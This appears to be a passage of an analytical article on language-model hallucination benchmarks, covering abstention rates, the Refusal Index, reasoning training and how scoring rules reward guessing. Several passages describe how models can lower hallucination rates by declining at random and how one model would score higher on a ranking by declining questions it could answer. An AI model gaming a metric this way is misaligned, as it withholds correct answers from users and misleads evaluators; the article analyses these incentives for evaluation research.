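The same split appears on version 1.1. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, close to Fable's, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol's is 55%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested.

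Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. More parameters seem to help a model store facts, while its tendency to decline to answer probably depends more on later training.

### What a low hallucination rate leaves out

The two Gemini 4 models must decline often to reach a hallucination rate of 4%. Fable 5.2, at different levels of reasoning effort, has the three highest net scores on version 1.1, the lowest of which is 64. The Gemini models therefore score no higher than 64, and with a 4% hallucination rate, that means their accuracy is at most about 66%. This is at least 13 percentage points below Fable's accuracy, and it means that the Gemini models decline or only partly answer about a third of the questions, or more.

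A model can have a low rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone. On the original version, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%, according to an earlier copy of the results from Artificial Analysis. Models of this size can't store many specialist facts, so they presumably reached these rates by declining nearly every question.

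A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random, which takes no awareness of what it knows. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because every miss is a wrong answer. If it instead declines 50 questions at random, it should get about 30 right and 20 wrong. The declined questions also count as misses, so the rate falls to 20/70, or 29%.

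The net score is harder to improve by declining at random, at least for strong models. In the example, random declining halves it from 20 to 10. But for a model that gets only 30 of 100 questions right, declining half of them at random would raise the net score from −40 to about −20. In November 2025, every model with a score below zero could have improved by declining at random. The leading models are now right far more often than wrong, so random declining would lower their scores.

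The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. It would answer 80% of questions correctly and still get 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

### Whether models decline the right questions

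AA-Omniscience gives models each question only once, so its results don't show how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. We can still narrow down that number for the models tested on the original version.

Gemini 4 Argon was right on about 87% of the questions it answered, again not counting partly right replies. If it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 87% of those correctly too. Its accuracy on the full set would then have been far above the 63% scored by the most accurate model in the table, so its choices of which questions to decline must have been far from random.

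How well the model chose which questions to answer depends on how many of the declined questions it could have answered. The next table shows three cases, counting partly right replies as declined. Each cell gives the share of questions the model attempted, first among those it could answer and then among those it could not.

| Share of declined questions the model could have answered | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
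|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 15% | 100%, 51% |
| One third | 78%, 21% | 91%, 61% |
| Half | 70%, 26% | 88%, 68% |

Even in the last case, Argon's gap is 44 percentage points, compared with 18 to 36 for ChatGPT in 2023, calculated the same way. The comparison is rough because the questions, grading and prompts were different, but it suggests that at least one leading model is now much better at choosing when to answer than ChatGPT was.

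The wider gap doesn't show that Argon is better than Astra at choosing which questions to decline. A model that misses about a third of the questions and declines only 18% can't have a very wide gap, however well it chooses. Argon may also have declined more questions that it could have answered, in which case the two models belong in different rows of the table.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem, the Refusal Index. For each question *q*, a model has some probability of declining and some probability of being wrong if it answers. The index is the rank correlation between the two:

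$$\mathrm{RI} = \rho_{\text{rank}}\bigl(P(\text{decline} \mid q),\; P(\text{wrong} \mid q)\bigr)$$

It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its chance of declining is unrelated to its chance of being wrong.

Suppose a model has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of getting three questions wrong. A cautious version declines them 40%, 70% and 95% of the time, and a bold version 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. Both have a Refusal Index of 1, because both decline more often the more likely they are to be wrong. But the cautious version declines about eight times as often overall, so their hallucination rates would be very different.

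The researchers tested 16 models on five datasets, estimating the index from two runs of each test. The index stayed stable when a model's refusal rate changed, and it ranked the models consistently whatever their accuracy. Models with high accuracy could still be unreliable at refusing.

But a high Refusal Index doesn't make a model safe to rely on. The bold version above has a perfect index but still answers 80% of the time when it has a 90% chance of being wrong. The index measures only discrimination, so a user also needs to know how cautious the model is.

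### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The newest models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some evidence suggests that training them to do so makes them abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or have no known answer. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also worsened in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. A carefully written prompt improved abstention but did not remove the problem.

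This may be because reasoning training mostly uses problems with a definite solution. A model rewarded for always reaching an answer gets little training in recognizing when a problem has no solution.

These results may not apply to gaps in a model's memory, since a model could get better at detecting faulty questions without getting better at detecting that it lacks a fact.

On AA-Omniscience, where the questions do have answers, raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from high to maximum increased its accuracy from 77% to 79%, while its share of wrong answers stayed at about 12% or 13%. But this compares one trained model at different effort settings, whereas *AbstentionBench* compares models with and without reasoning training. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also reason before answering, but their hallucination rates are 51% and 15%, which suggests that much depends on the rest of their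 training.

### Whether grading encourages guessing

The 2025 version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade their models. Most of the widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. Developers who choose training methods by their scores on such tests will end up with models that guess, even if nobody intends it.

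Accuracy and net score rank the models differently in the Gemini results. Argon, the newer model, scored 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy but 9 points higher on net score. A test that counted only right answers would therefore have ranked Argon lower. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from lucky guesses that Argon no longer makes, although it may also have known slightly less.

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose even though it declined to answer more often, so accuracy and abstention don't have to conflict. On questions with short free-form answers, a blind guess is rarely right, so a model loses few points by skipping the questions where its guesses are worst. The incentive to guess should be stronger on multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

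These trends are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, made the same argument about developers' incentives, and the hallucination rates of Google's and OpenAI's models have since fallen sharply. But both companies changed many things between models, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had a hallucination rate of 92% long after the test came out. Showing that grading caused the decline would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

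Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it:

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is the earlier break-even rule solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. But the prompt's only guidance is that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, so a model that declined to answer whenever it was less than 80% confident would be following the instructions reasonably and would lose points for it.

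Some models hardly abstained more when a prompt raised the penalty, although others did respond to an explicit threshold. This suggests that stating the penalty in a prompt may not be enough to stop a model trained to guess. It doesn't count against the argument about grading, which is about what training rewards.

The models' ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues consider reducing it to half a point, which would lower the break-even confidence to 33%. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra would then lead Gemini 4 Argon by about 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3 points, Argon would lead by about 28 to 6. On version 1.1, a 3-point penalty would cut Fable's score from 67 to about 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could beat that with an accuracy of about 50%. Astra or Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check an answer, but a Gemini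 4 model may be better where a mistake would be serious and hard to spot.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the technical documents released with a new model, but these results can be hard to compare with outside tests. OpenAI, for example, has an internal hallucination benchmark. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement also gave only the highest score the model reached on each test at any level of reasoning effort. Unless readers know the prompt and how abstentions were scored, they can't tell whether a better result reflects more knowledge or more caution.

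Even a scoring rule meant to reward abstention can discourage correct answers. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 currently earns about 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate. If it correctly answered an additional 1% of the benchmark's questions, all of which it now declines, it would gain 0.1 points for accuracy but lose slightly more for its hallucination rate, and its total would fall from 10.04 to 10.00. At its present scores, Fable would therefore do better on the index by declining those questions, even if it were certain of the answers.
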